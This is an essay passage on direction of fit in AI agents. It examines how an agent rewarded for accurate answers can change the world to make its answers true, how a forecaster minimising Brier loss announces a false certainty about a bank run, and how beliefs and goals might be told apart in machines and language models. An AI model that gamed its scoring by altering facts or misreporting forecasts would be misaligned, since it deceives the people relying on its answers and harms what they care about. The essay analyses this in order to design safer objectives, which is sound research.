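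The designer must also decide what "left alone" means. If the agent's ordinary duties include restarting the server when it hangs, the server might have a 0.8 chance of being up with the agent at work and a 0.5 chance with the agent idle. A forecast of 0.5 would mislead an owner who takes the usual restarts for granted. Farquhar and colleagues prefer a default drawn from a trustworthy policy, which here would include the restarts, but no formula determines which policy the owner has in mind. The same choice arises in Scientist AI's safety check, which compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of releasing none. Bengio and colleagues say that this assumes silence is the cautious option, and that situations in which silence is dangerous need a separate analysis.

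A wrong causal diagram can restore the incentive without anyone noticing. Suppose the designer estimates the baseline from the day's network traffic, believing that the agent can't affect it. If the agent can flood the network, it can make the server's failure look inevitable in the estimate, and answer accordingly. The diagram is missing an arrow from the agent's actions to the traffic. Everitt and colleagues reply that causal relationships often follow from how the designer builds the agent and its objective. That is true of the arrows into the score, which the designer controls, but much less true of the arrows between an agent's actions and a working computer network.

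### No reason to protect the server

Everitt and colleagues' definition of a control incentive leaves out side effects. If every optimal plan breaks something that has no bearing on the score, the agent will break it without having a control incentive on it. Suppose a stress test carries a penalty of 0.01 and reveals for certain whether the server would have lasted until noon, but crashes it in the process. Under baseline scoring, the total penalty is 0.01 for running the test and 0.05 for reading the log, so the agent runs the test. It can then correctly report that the server would have been up. This isn't inverted fit, because the agent didn't crash the server to suit its answer, but an owner who hears "up" and plans around it will find the server down.

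According to Farquhar and colleagues, the safety of their method depends on what they call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate part of the world are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. It is hard to prove that a system is stable, but one bad outcome is enough to show that it isn't, as with the users whose preferences drifted under random recommendations.

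Read-only access would prevent both the shutdown and the stress test, but it limits what the agent can do and leaves its goal unchanged. A designer could also add a penalty for crashing the server by any means. With a penalty of 0.05, the stress test comes to 0.06, and the agent reads the log instead. If the log is missing, the alternative is to leave the server alone, which comes to 0.16, so the agent runs the test. With baseline scoring, the designer doesn't need a penalty large enough to outweigh the reward for changing the answer, but still has to decide how much damage an answer is worth.

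## Questions whose answer depends on the agent

Tying a question to a date or scoring the answer against a baseline works when the question is about a fact that the agent could have left unchanged. Some questions have no such fact. Learning what a drug does requires giving it to someone, publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, and an agent asked what it will do tomorrow determines the answer by deciding what to do.

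### Experiments and destructive tests

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a drug helps people recover from an infection. It divides 200 patients at random into two equal groups, gives the drug to one and a dummy pill to the other, and finds that 60 people recover in the first group and 45 in the second. If the drug explains the difference, about 15 people recovered because of the trial. If the agent had instead been asked how many of the 200 would recover if left alone, giving the drug would have changed the number it was trying to count.

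But the question was about a regularity, namely how much more likely a patient is to recover with the drug than without it. The agent decides who takes the drug but does not control what happens next. Direction of fit therefore depends on the question, and an experimenter may set the individual cases but not the regularity.

An agent could still cheat by grinding an established antibiotic into the tablets, so that the patients who take them do better. This changes the target fact, which is inverted fit, if the question is about those tablets, but it only spoils the evidence if the question is about the compound named on the label. Giving the tablets to the youngest patients would spoil the evidence whichever question is asked. Random assignment prevents that by letting the agent create cases but not choose which patients go into which group.

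Destructive tests work the same way. The only sure way to see whether a fuse melts under too much current is to overload it, which ruins it. An inspector with a batch of 10,000 might overload 200 and find that 6 fail to melt in time. The inspector can then estimate that 3 per cent of the 9,800 untested fuses would also fail, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. Even with a single fuse, the test reveals a property that the fuse already had. The test destroys the fuse without changing the answer, just as an agent that kills a lawn to test a liquid for poison doesn't change whether the liquid is poisonous.

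Finding something out is harder when the test alters the quantity it measures. If an agent puts a thermometer at 20°C into 200 grams of tea at 80°C, and the thermometer takes as much heat to warm as 10 grams of water, both settle at (200 × 80 + 10 × 20)/210, or about 77.1°C. The reading gives the tea's temperature after the thermometer has cooled it, though an agent that knows the masses can calculate the original 80°C.

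Suppose the agent can choose its thermometer and is scored on the tea's temperature when it answers. At first it knows only that the tea is between 60°C and 90°C. A huge thermometer, equivalent to 2,000 grams of water, would bring the tea to between 23.6°C and 26.4°C, so the agent would know the answer to within three degrees before reading the scale. This is a partial version of painting the door, since the more the thermometer changes the tea's temperature, the less the agent has left to find out. If the agent is scored on the original temperature instead, it will prefer the small thermometer. When it works back from the reading to the original temperature, a reading error of half a degree becomes an error of 5.5 degrees with the huge thermometer but stays at about half a degree with the small one.

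Specifying a date doesn't help if the test creates what it records. Someone who has never thought about a new bridge may form an opinion of it only when a pollster asks, so there was no earlier opinion to report. The pollster can instead try to find out how people would respond to a neutrally worded question. This is again a regularity, although someone has to decide which wording is neutral, much as someone has to decide what "left alone" means for a baseline. Experiments therefore complicate the definition of a belief-like goal, but the definition still works, because once the designer has stated the regularity or the date, the answer has to match a fact that the agent doesn't get to decide.

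### Forecasts that change the outcome

People who read that a bank may fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail. Suppose an agent publishes a probability r of a bank run, and the chance of a run then becomes

f(r) = 0.1 + 0.8r.

Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point if f(r) = r, and they treat this as the standard of honesty, because it is a forecast that the expert still believes after making it. Here the only fixed point is 0.5. The expected Brier loss of announcing r is

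f(r)(1 − r)² + (1 − f(r))r² = 0.1 + 0.6r(1 − r).

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the highest loss. An agent that minimises its loss will announce 0 or 1, though it believes neither. If it announces 1, the real chance becomes 0.9. The misreport adds 0.01 to the loss, but the loss from uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Emily makes a similar trade in the Imps case, where one false belief makes ten other facts easy to predict. Here the agent combines a false report with inverted fit, and it needs no brush because the report itself changes the fact. Announcing 0 does equally well, so the score does not favour saving the bank.

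A weaker influence produces a smaller distortion. If announcing a forecast r makes the chance f(r) = 0.24 + 0.2r, the honest forecast is 0.3, but the agent does best by announcing about 0.23, which makes the chance about 0.29. Under the Brier loss, a best forecast r strictly between 0 and 1 differs from the resulting chance by the slope of f times (r − 0.5). The distortion disappears only if the forecast has no influence or the best forecast is one half.

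Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast that matches the probabilities it produces (a fixed point) can score worse than one that doesn't, even when there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world's responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly generated linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 from the fixed point.

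A designer who knows how strongly a yes-or-no forecast can influence the outcome can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to honest as required. The rewards then become extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. For yes-or-no forecasts, Chan constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation in a model that includes audits.

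### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Machine-learning researchers met the same difficulty in models that change the data they are supposed to predict. For example, when a lender starts using a model to approve loans, applicants adjust their behaviour to suit it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes two properties one might want in such a model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using it. It is performatively optimal if its loss on those data is at least as low as the loss any other model would have on the data that would result from using that other model.

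In the bank example, 0.5 is stable while 0 and 1 are optimal. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would better match the chance it produces, with that chance held fixed, so any mismatch counts against the forecast. Under optimality, a forecast can also score well by moving the chance somewhere easier to predict. This distinction is close to a mathematical version of the two directions of fit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, compares the setting to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. An optimal forecaster uses the advantage of moving first, which a forecaster with a belief-like goal has to forgo.

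Repeated correction can lead to a stable forecast. If the agent announces 0.9, the chance is 0.82. If it then announces 0.82, the chance is 0.756. Each correction shrinks the gap from the fixed point, 0.5, by a fifth, so after ten corrections the forecast is about 0.04 away. *Performative Prediction* proves that retraining settles in this way if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't respond too sharply to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

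Oesterheld and colleagues favour such procedures for AI forecasters because they never reward the forecaster for its choice of outcome. Prediction markets can have a similar effect. If each trader has little weight in the market, none gains much by moving the price to influence the event, and the price ends up near a fixed point.

Others regard stability as second best. *Performative Prediction* shows that a stable model can come close to the lowest achievable loss, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model's loss can also be much higher, and develops methods for minimising the loss directly. These methods suit a lender with a desire-like goal, who wants to lose less money and is content to do so by changing how applicants behave. On the bank run, the same methods would give an answer of 0 or 1.

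An honest forecast can do harm here, though, because announcing a 0.5 probability of a bank run makes a run five times as likely as announcing 0 does. A counterfactual oracle would report the probability of a run if nobody sees the forecast, which is about 0.1 if silence has the same effect as announcing 0. A regulator could use that figure in private, but it would be wrong for a bank whose customers had just read a forecast of 0.5.

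### Several consistent forecasts, or none

In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example, the chance of a run depends on the forecast, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The agent could announce any of the three and be right. Repeatedly correcting a forecast that starts below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 leads to 0.9. An agent that minimises Brier loss would instead announce that a run is certain. The chance of a run would then be about 0.95 and the expected loss 0.054, compared with 0.09 for honestly announcing 0.1.

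It is unclear what a belief-like answer would be in this case. Requiring a fixed point guarantees that the answer will match the outcome, but evidence about the bank doesn't favour one fixed point over another. Whoever chooses between 0.1 and 0.9 is choosing whether the bank will probably survive. Under repeated correction, the starting forecast determines which fixed point is reached. This removes the agent's motive, but the bank's future still depends on an arbitrary number. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a forecaster should ideally either not think about influencing the world at all or choose good fixed points over bad ones. Choosing good fixed points gives the forecaster a desire-like goal alongside the belief-like one. It seems better for the agent to give the person who asked all three numbers and let them choose which to publish.

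Some situations have no fixed point. A fixed point always exists if the chance of a run varies continuously with the forecast, but a sudden jump can remove it. Suppose a regulator guarantees all deposits whenever the published forecast is 0.5 or more, which lowers the chance of a run to 0.1, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 0.7. Every published forecast is then wrong. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how a political prediction market can make its own forecast wrong, because supporters of the favourite see no need to vote or because the other side rallies. It adds that a price has such effects only once it becomes common knowledge durable enough to organise behaviour. Most forecasts never become common knowledge of this kind, and for them f is nearly flat.

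If no published figure would match the resulting chance of a run, the agent can still report how the chance depends on the figure. Here it is 0.7 if the figure is below a half and 0.1 otherwise. Publishing a number doesn't change that rule, so it is the kind of regularity researchers look for in a drug trial. Boeken and colleagues also turn to conditional forecasts. For example, the agent might put the chance of a run at 0.2 if a tenth of depositors withdraw on Monday and at 0.9 if half of them do. If a forecast affects the run only through those withdrawals, it can change which case happens but not the chance of a run in each case. Scoring these forecasts is still a problem because only one case ever happens, and an agent that can sway depositors gains by steering them towards whichever case is easier to predict.

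A self-affecting forecast with one fixed point therefore only complicates the definition of a belief-like goal. If there are several fixed points, the definition narrows down the answers but doesn't select one. If there are none, the person asking has to change the question.

### What the agent itself will do

Suppose someone asks a delivery robot whether it will be in the hall at three o'clock. The robot is free that afternoon and could go there or stay beside its charger. It can't look up the answer, because the answer depends on what it decides to do.

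Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with two remarks about the future. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention, although the grammar is the same. Anscombe refuses to explain the difference by appeal to intuition and looks instead at how a speaker would justify each remark. Someone who expects to be sick cites evidence, such as a bad oyster, while someone who is going for a walk says what the walk is for. If the speaker simply doesn't go, the mistake is in what they did, as it was for the shopper who came home with margarine.

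The same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler discuss the remark "I am going to fail this exam", which is a prediction if the student hasn't studied and an intention if the student means to fail to impress a love interest. Likewise, if a robot says "I'll be in the hall at three", that is a prediction if a technician has arranged to carry it there and an intention if the robot is going to drive there itself.

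David Velleman holds that an intention is a kind of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first described intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations" that a person holds out of a desire to see them come true, and that represent themselves as such. On his account, people have a general desire to know what they are doing. Once I expect to take a walk, walking will confirm the expectation and staying at home will refute it, so the desire for self-knowledge gives me a motive to walk. This motive is essential because an expectation can fulfill itself without being an intention. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* gives the example of an insomniac whose expectation of lying awake may well keep him awake, though he doesn't intend to be.

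The desire in this account is close to a know-whether goal about one's own conduct, and Velleman's agent achieves it as the painter does, by making something true and so coming to know it. Velleman thinks people ordinarily act on purpose in this way, although the same behavior looks like a malfunction in a machine asked about a door. He distinguishes accepting a proposition "so as to reflect the truth" from accepting it "so as to create the truth", and counts both as belief because both aim at accepting only what is true.

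Critics object to both halves of the account. Michael Bratman argues that a general wish to confirm one's expectations would also push people to fulfil unwelcome ones, such as the expectation of tripping over a step. Paul Grice complained that forming beliefs without prior evidence would make deciding "a case of licensed wishful thinking". One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that someone may form a belief without prior evidence if they know that it will be true, and well supported, once they have formed it. Rae Langton and others doubt that this is enough. An example from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the worry with a card that has whatever colour you believe it has. Believing it is blue would make you right, but you wouldn't have found out its colour.

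Like a bank run, the card has two fixed points, "blue" and "red". Holton, in *Free Will XV*, likewise concludes from Velleman's view of intentions that we may be in a position to affirm either of two incompatible statements, and that whichever we affirm will be correct. If the robot always does what it says it will do, either "I'll be in the hall" or "I'll be at the charger" would be a true answer. Accuracy can't decide between them, so the robot needs some other reason to go or stay.

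Marušić and Schwenkler agree that intentions are beliefs, but hold that such a belief is justified only if the person sees the action as worthwhile, not just holding the belief. They also argue that evidence bears on these beliefs differently from other beliefs. Someone who learns that a plan will be difficult may avoid temptation or try harder instead of becoming less confident. In their view, treating one's own free action as just another event to predict is what Sartre called bad faith.

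The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who intends to post some bills on the way to work but doesn't believe they will, because they know they are forgetful. A landlord waiting for the money would want a forecast that allowed for the forgetting. A robot's owner is in the same position, and would presumably prefer a forecast based on the robot's record to a statement of what it intends to do.

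### Predicting a choice while making it

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can rationally predict its own choice before making it. Some hold that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that you can't rationally have credences about which option you will choose while you are still choosing. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, names Wolfgang Spohn, Isaac Levi and Huw Price among the defenders of this thesis, and rejects arguments for it based on agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory.

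A common way to measure someone's credence is to see which bets they would accept. But if someone is deciding whether to paint a door, offering them good odds that they will paint it gives them a reason to paint it, so the bet changes what it was supposed to measure. A scoring rule does the same to an agent that forecasts its own acts. The agent may still have a credence about what it will do, even though these methods are faulty ways to measure it. For example, a robot whose log shows that it went to the hall on nine of its last ten free afternoons has grounds for a credence of about 0.9 that it will go again, even before it decides.

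Levi defends the thesis against another critic, Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), accepts that Hájek refutes some of the arguments for the thesis but thinks he misses its most plausible version and the best argument for it. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, find a valid core in the thesis and trace some of the disagreement to terminology. Part of the difficulty is explaining what makes a choice seem open, and Fernandes contrasts two kinds of answer in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*. The first, found in Velleman's account and in one by James Joyce and Jenann Ismael, is that agents can justifiably form certain beliefs that their evidence doesn't constrain. The second, which draws on Levi, appeals only to the agent's ignorance of what it will decide.

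An outside observer may also be unable to predict an agent's choice. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free choice won't always be predictable, even with full information about the agent and its circumstances. For example, the agent might read each prediction and do the opposite. If the observer has to show it a plain yes or no, neither will be correct, just as no published number was correct for the bank with the deposit guarantee.

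The definition of a belief-like goal fails for questions about an agent's own choices. The definition requires a fact that the agent isn't meant to determine, but an owner who asks where the robot will be at three expects the robot to decide that. A baseline doesn't help either, because the owner doesn't want to know where the robot would have been if it had made no decision.

Part of the answer can still be belief-like. Suppose the robot gets stuck on one trip in ten. Once it decides to go to the hall, it should forecast a 0.9 chance of getting there, without rounding up to sound determined. Its expected Brier loss is then 0.09, but if it stays at the charger, it can forecast 0 and lose nothing. Rewarding accurate forecasts therefore gives the robot a reason never to leave its charger. Forbidding it to influence the fact would be pointless, because the fact is its own movement, but the designer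 can require it to decide whether the trip is worth making without counting its forecast score, and to make the forecast afterwards. An agent built on Velleman's account would struggle to meet that requirement, because wanting to know what it will do is part of what moves it to act.

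## Whether a machine's beliefs and goals can be told apart

A designer who requires a robot to choose its destination before forecasting its arrival assumes that the robot keeps its forecasts separate from its goals. A rule such as "correct the answer and leave the door alone" depends on the same assumption, because something in the machine must count as its answer and something else as its goal. But someone who sees only what a machine does may be unable to tell the two apart, and some machines may not have a separate part for each.

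### The same choices from different beliefs

A single choice rarely reveals what an agent believes. Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. Decision theorists try to separate such explanations by considering many preferences at once. In the theory that Richard Jeffrey proposed and Ethan Bolker axiomatised, even a complete list of an agent's preferences usually fits more than one combination of beliefs and desires.

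Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains how this works. The agent has preferences between propositions, such as "the door is red" and "I paint the door". Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability U. Its desirability is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable they are. Bolker proved that some pair of P and U represents any preferences that satisfy the theory's axioms, and he worked out which other pairs represent the same preferences. On a scale where a proposition that is bound to be true has desirability 0, these are

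P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)),

where a is positive and 1 + cU(A) is positive for every proposition A. If c is positive, the new description gives more probability to what the agent likes and less to what it dislikes, and the change in desirability makes up for this.

The forum post *probability is real and value is complex* gives the example of a traveller who can take the left or right path but doesn't know which of two worlds they are in. In the "city" world, the left path leads to a splendid city and the right path to bandits. In the "village" world, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The table applies the formulas with a = 1 and c = 0.5.

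| Path and world | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, city world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Left, village world | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right, city world | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right, village world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

With P and U, going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right has −0.25. With P′ and U′, the figures are about 0.22 and −0.29. The traveller goes left in either case, and every other comparison between propositions built from these four possibilities is also the same.

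The two descriptions disagree about what the traveller believes. Under P, the choice of path is not evidence about which world this is. Under P′, going left is evidence that the city is there, since the traveller's credence in the city world is about 0.67 on going left and 0.29 on going right. The traveller's preferences don't determine whether it expects the city's presence to vary with its choice of path. This is a problem for anyone looking for inverted fit, who needs to know whether an agent expects a fact to vary with what it does.

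This freedom has limits. If the agent ranks a proposition level with certainty, that proposition has the same probability in every description, as Broome notes. Being in the city world is one such proposition here, with probability 0.5 under both P and P′. So if an agent doesn't care what colour a door is, its preferences can fix its credence about the colour, though not how that credence varies with its own actions. The freedom disappears if the agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because c must then be 0. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes geometrically between cases where the probabilities are unique and cases where they aren't.

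Other theories determine an agent's probabilities by using more preferences, including preferences between gambles that attach any prize to any event, even when the event could not cause the prize. One of Broome's examples is a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey considered it an advantage of his theory that it didn't need such gambles. A designer can stage many of them in a simulation, but the results are informative only if the machine accepts the gambles as described.

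Some readers of the forum post suspected that the whole thing was a mathematical trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports a related objection, that an agent who can be represented as having certain probabilities and utilities needn't actually have them. It credits Lyle Zynda with one response, that facts independent of an agent's preferences determine its degrees of belief. This response is more promising for a machine than for a person. If a program stores 0.5 in a register and uses it as a probability in its calculations, an engineer can read the register and has a good reason to prefer P to P′.

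### Goals without an assumption of competence

Jeffrey and Bolker assume that the agent's preferences are coherent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inferring a goal from behaviour is much harder without that assumption. They imagine an observer who knows the agent's policy, which is what the agent would do in every situation, so further watching can't help. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes.

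Any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because one can always pair the reward function with a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. Suppose an agent, asked about a door's colour, looks at the door in daylight and paints it red in the dark. All of these descriptions fit:

- The agent wants its answer to match the door, and it plans well. In the dark, painting is the surest method.
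- It values looking in daylight and painting in the dark for their own sake, and always does what it values most at that moment.
- It values nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- It wants its answer to be wrong, and it always chooses the action that serves this aim worst.

Only the agent that paints in order to be right shows inverted fit. The agent that wants to be wrong behaves the same way because its goal and its way of planning are both reversed, and the reversals cancel out.

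Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest description of an agent doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the description. Once the policy is given, a few extra lines of code are enough to describe an agent that values exactly what it does, or one that values nothing. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. A description that people would accept as accurate has to contain much more. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the description would have to record why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these odd descriptions are among the simplest in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue only informally that sensible descriptions are longer, and present this as a conjecture.

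They propose adding what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People rely on such assumptions when they judge one another. If someone misses a train they could easily have caught, we don't usually conclude that they wanted to miss it.

Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of machines that learn what people want, but the theorem would apply equally to people trying to learn what a machine wants. People, though, can do more than watch the machine. In a traditional planner, the goal is a separate input, so an engineer can replace "know whether the door is red" with "make the door green" and run the same planner again. If the plan changes, that rules out the fixed routine. This test is harder with a trained neural network, because the reward shaped the network's weights during training and isn't stored as an input that anyone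 can swap.

### Reports and orders inside a system

Looking inside a machine might not be enough to tell its beliefs from its goals if its parts communicate by signals that are both reports and orders. David Lewis noticed this ambiguity in 1969, using what he called signalling games. A sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two messages. A receiver sees only the message and chooses one of two acts. Both players win if the act suits the state. Once they have a successful code, one message always goes with state 1 and act 1. That message could mean "state 1 holds" or "do act 1", much like Millikan's representations that both describe and direct.

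Lewis suggested distinguishing indicatives from imperatives by who has to deliberate, and Simon Huttegger (2007) modeled this in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*. A message is an imperative if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver has to act without deliberating. It is an indicative if the sender passes on what it sees and the receiver has to work out what to do. In the model, the players score only if the right one deliberates and the act suits the state.

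Huttegger applies the idea to animals. Vervet monkeys usually run up a tree at once when they hear the leopard alarm call, so the call resembles an order. When they hear the snake call, they stand up and look around, and each has to decide what to do next. California ground squirrels have one call associated with hawks and another with ground predators, but they sometimes use the hawk call for a ground predator that is already close and the ground predator call for a hawk that is still far away. The calls seem to depend more on how urgent the danger is than on the kind of predator.

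Critics have objected that deliberation is the wrong test. Michael Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, wants models to use the criteria linguists use to distinguish clause types. According to Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, Kevin Zollman objects that Huttegger's messages still reveal both the state and the act. Zollman thinks an indicative should reveal only the state and an imperative only the act.

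Zollman's own game has one sender and two receivers, who must do different things. For example, two porters might have to stand at opposite doors, with the first porter on the left in state 1 and on the right in state 2. The sender can send both porters the same message, and each then works out where to go. That message reveals the state but not the act, because it sends one porter left and the other right. The sender can instead tell one porter "left" and the other "right". "Left" reveals what its hearer will do but not the state, because the first porter hears it in state 1 and the second hears it in state 2.

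Chen points out that in both models a message is a single unit, so no part of it can mark the difference between, say, "The door is closed" and "Close the door". In Chen's game, a message has two parts, and the receiver can see something that the sender can't. One part can serve as a marker of whether the receiver needs that extra information, and the other can describe the situation. Simulated players sometimes learned to use the parts in this way. In about a third of the runs that ended with a fully successful code, the two parts had independent meanings. In the rest, the meaning of at least one part depended on the other. Chen accepts that someone could read the marker as just another report about the world.

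Zollman's condition is the most useful for an engineer examining a system with several components. If a camera writes "door open" to a record that the heating, the alarm and the cleaning robot all use for different purposes, the entry works like a report, while a signal that always starts the same motor works more like an order. But these tests describe signals that are working properly, and direction of fit concerns what should happen when there is a mismatch. If the record has "door open" and the door is shut, an engineer who knows how much information the entry normally carries still won't know whether to correct the entry or open the door.

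### One quantity for perception and action

In an example from an artificial life conference, a robot designed to shake hands has no separate beliefs and goals. It has a stored expectation of how a handshake goes, and a single parameter determines how far it revises that expectation when it takes someone's hand. At a low setting, the robot doesn't revise the expectation and its handshake is forceful, while at a high setting it adopts whatever the person does and its handshake is limp.

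An example with invented numbers shows how the parameter affects direction of fit. Suppose the robot expects hands to move 10 centimetres up and down, and the person moves theirs 4. If the robot revises its expectation completely, it adopts 4 and follows along. If it doesn't revise it at all, it forces the hand to move 10. Halfway between, its expectation becomes 7 and it pulls the hand to 7. The expectation works like a belief when the robot revises it completely and like a desire when the robot doesn't revise it at all. If someone asked how far this person's hand moves in a handshake, a robot that never revised its expectation would answer "10 centimetres" and could cite the movement it had forced as proof.

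Active inference, a theory of the brain that also serves as a design for artificial agents, generalises this idea. An agent has a model that predicts its sensory input, and it tries to keep down a single quantity, free energy, which roughly measures how badly the model fits that input. It can do this by changing the model, which is perception, or by changing the input, which is action. On this account, when a person reaches for a mug, the brain predicts that the hand is already there, and reflexes move the hand until the prediction is true. The brain also gives less weight, or "precision", to the signals that show the hand is still at the person's side, because otherwise it would correct the prediction instead of moving the hand.

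*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) objects that one state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it on the mug. The theory therefore implies that people don't perceive an action until they have completed it. But people monitor their movements and can correct a reach when something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) restates the problem as a zero-sum trade-off in which giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the senses. It also seems obvious that someone can think one outcome the most likely while wanting another.

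A broader objection to active inference is that it eliminates desire. According to *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018), the value of an outcome corresponds to the logarithm of its prior probability, so the theory needs no separate representation of value. An agent that wants a door to be red could have a prior of 0.9 for seeing red and 0.1 for seeing green. The strength of its preference for red over green is then the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or about 2.2. The prior of 0.9 alone does not show whether the agent expects to see red or wants to.

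Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reply in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* that the critics conflate different versions of the theory. They argue that models of decision-making contain desires in the everyday sense, although these are formally called priors, while models of motor control, such as the account of reaching for a mug, needn't contain them. *Active Inference* (2026) applies the same reading to artificial agents, treating an agent's current estimates of the hidden state of the world as belief-like and its prior preferences over what it will observe as desire-like.

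This reply seems right for the decision models. When the agent sees a green door, it changes its estimate of the door's colour, but its preference for red stays at 0.9 and may lead it to fetch the paint. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) also describes agents that have a desired distribution over future outcomes, and explains why these preferences must enter the calculation differently from beliefs about what is possible. An agent that treated the desired distribution as evidence would in effect pick a goal by how desirable it was and only then look for an action, without considering whether the goal was achievable.

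The reply doesn't help the handshake robot, which has only one stored expectation. Not everyone in the field wants to separate beliefs from desires, either. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the dichotomy is unnecessary, and treats desire as a layered inference that starts from the agent's own emotional state. Even an agent that keeps its beliefs apart from its preferences may settle a question by changing the fact, as agents rewarded for reducing their own uncertainty do.

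### Beliefs and desires in language models

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. It succeeds only by fitting its predictions to the text, so its direction of fit seems to be mostly mind-to-world. This is less clear when the model writes, because it produces text one piece at a time and its earlier predictions become part of the text it is predicting. If it begins a story with a red door, it will probably keep the door red, and its predictions about the story will be right partly because it wrote the story.

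Further training turns the base model into a chat model by rewarding some replies over others. The chat model refuses certain requests and keeps returning to a particular style, which looks more like wanting something. But one can read a refusal as expressing either a desire or a belief, and in ordinary use both readings predict the same replies.

Michael Smith's test might show whether a model's tendency to refuse a topic is a belief or a desire. A researcher could insert earlier replies in which the assistant had discussed the topic freely, and see whether the tendency weakened, as a belief should, or persisted, as a desire should. Continued refusal wouldn't settle the question, though, because some beliefs also persist despite contrary evidence.

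A language agent adds memory, planning and the ability to act to a language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that such agents have beliefs and desires according to most theories of belief and desire. Their main example is a set of agents in a simulated town, built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in 2023. Each agent has a written backstory, including its goals, and a "memory stream" to which the program adds its observations. The language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there and changed its plans to suit them.

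Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term narrow dispositionalism for theories on which an agent believes or desires something if it is disposed to behave and think in the right ways. Robert Stalnaker's version defines a desire by what the agent would do if its beliefs were true, and a belief by what it would do to satisfy its desires. The party planner has these dispositions. Much simpler systems may have them too, since these theories require no particular internal structure. Theories that also require conscious experience are harder for a machine to satisfy.

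The dispositional argument supports the claim that a language agent has beliefs and desires, but it does little to help tell them apart. Because Stalnaker defines each by reference to the other, an observer could offset a change in one with a change in the other, much as Bolker's formulas do with probability and desirability. The stored text is a better guide, because anyone can read its sentences and sort them into beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the agent's belief that P is a sentence stating P in its memory stream, and that its desire for P is a sentence of the form "You desire that P".

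Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) sort the records more formally in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, which defines beliefs, desires and intentions as separate types of entry. An engineer can ask which beliefs led to a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, and when each entry was valid. They tried the scheme with language models and in a working system for programming agents. With such records, the owner of a painted door could check whether the agent intended to paint it, and whether that intention served a desire for a red door or a desire to know the colour.

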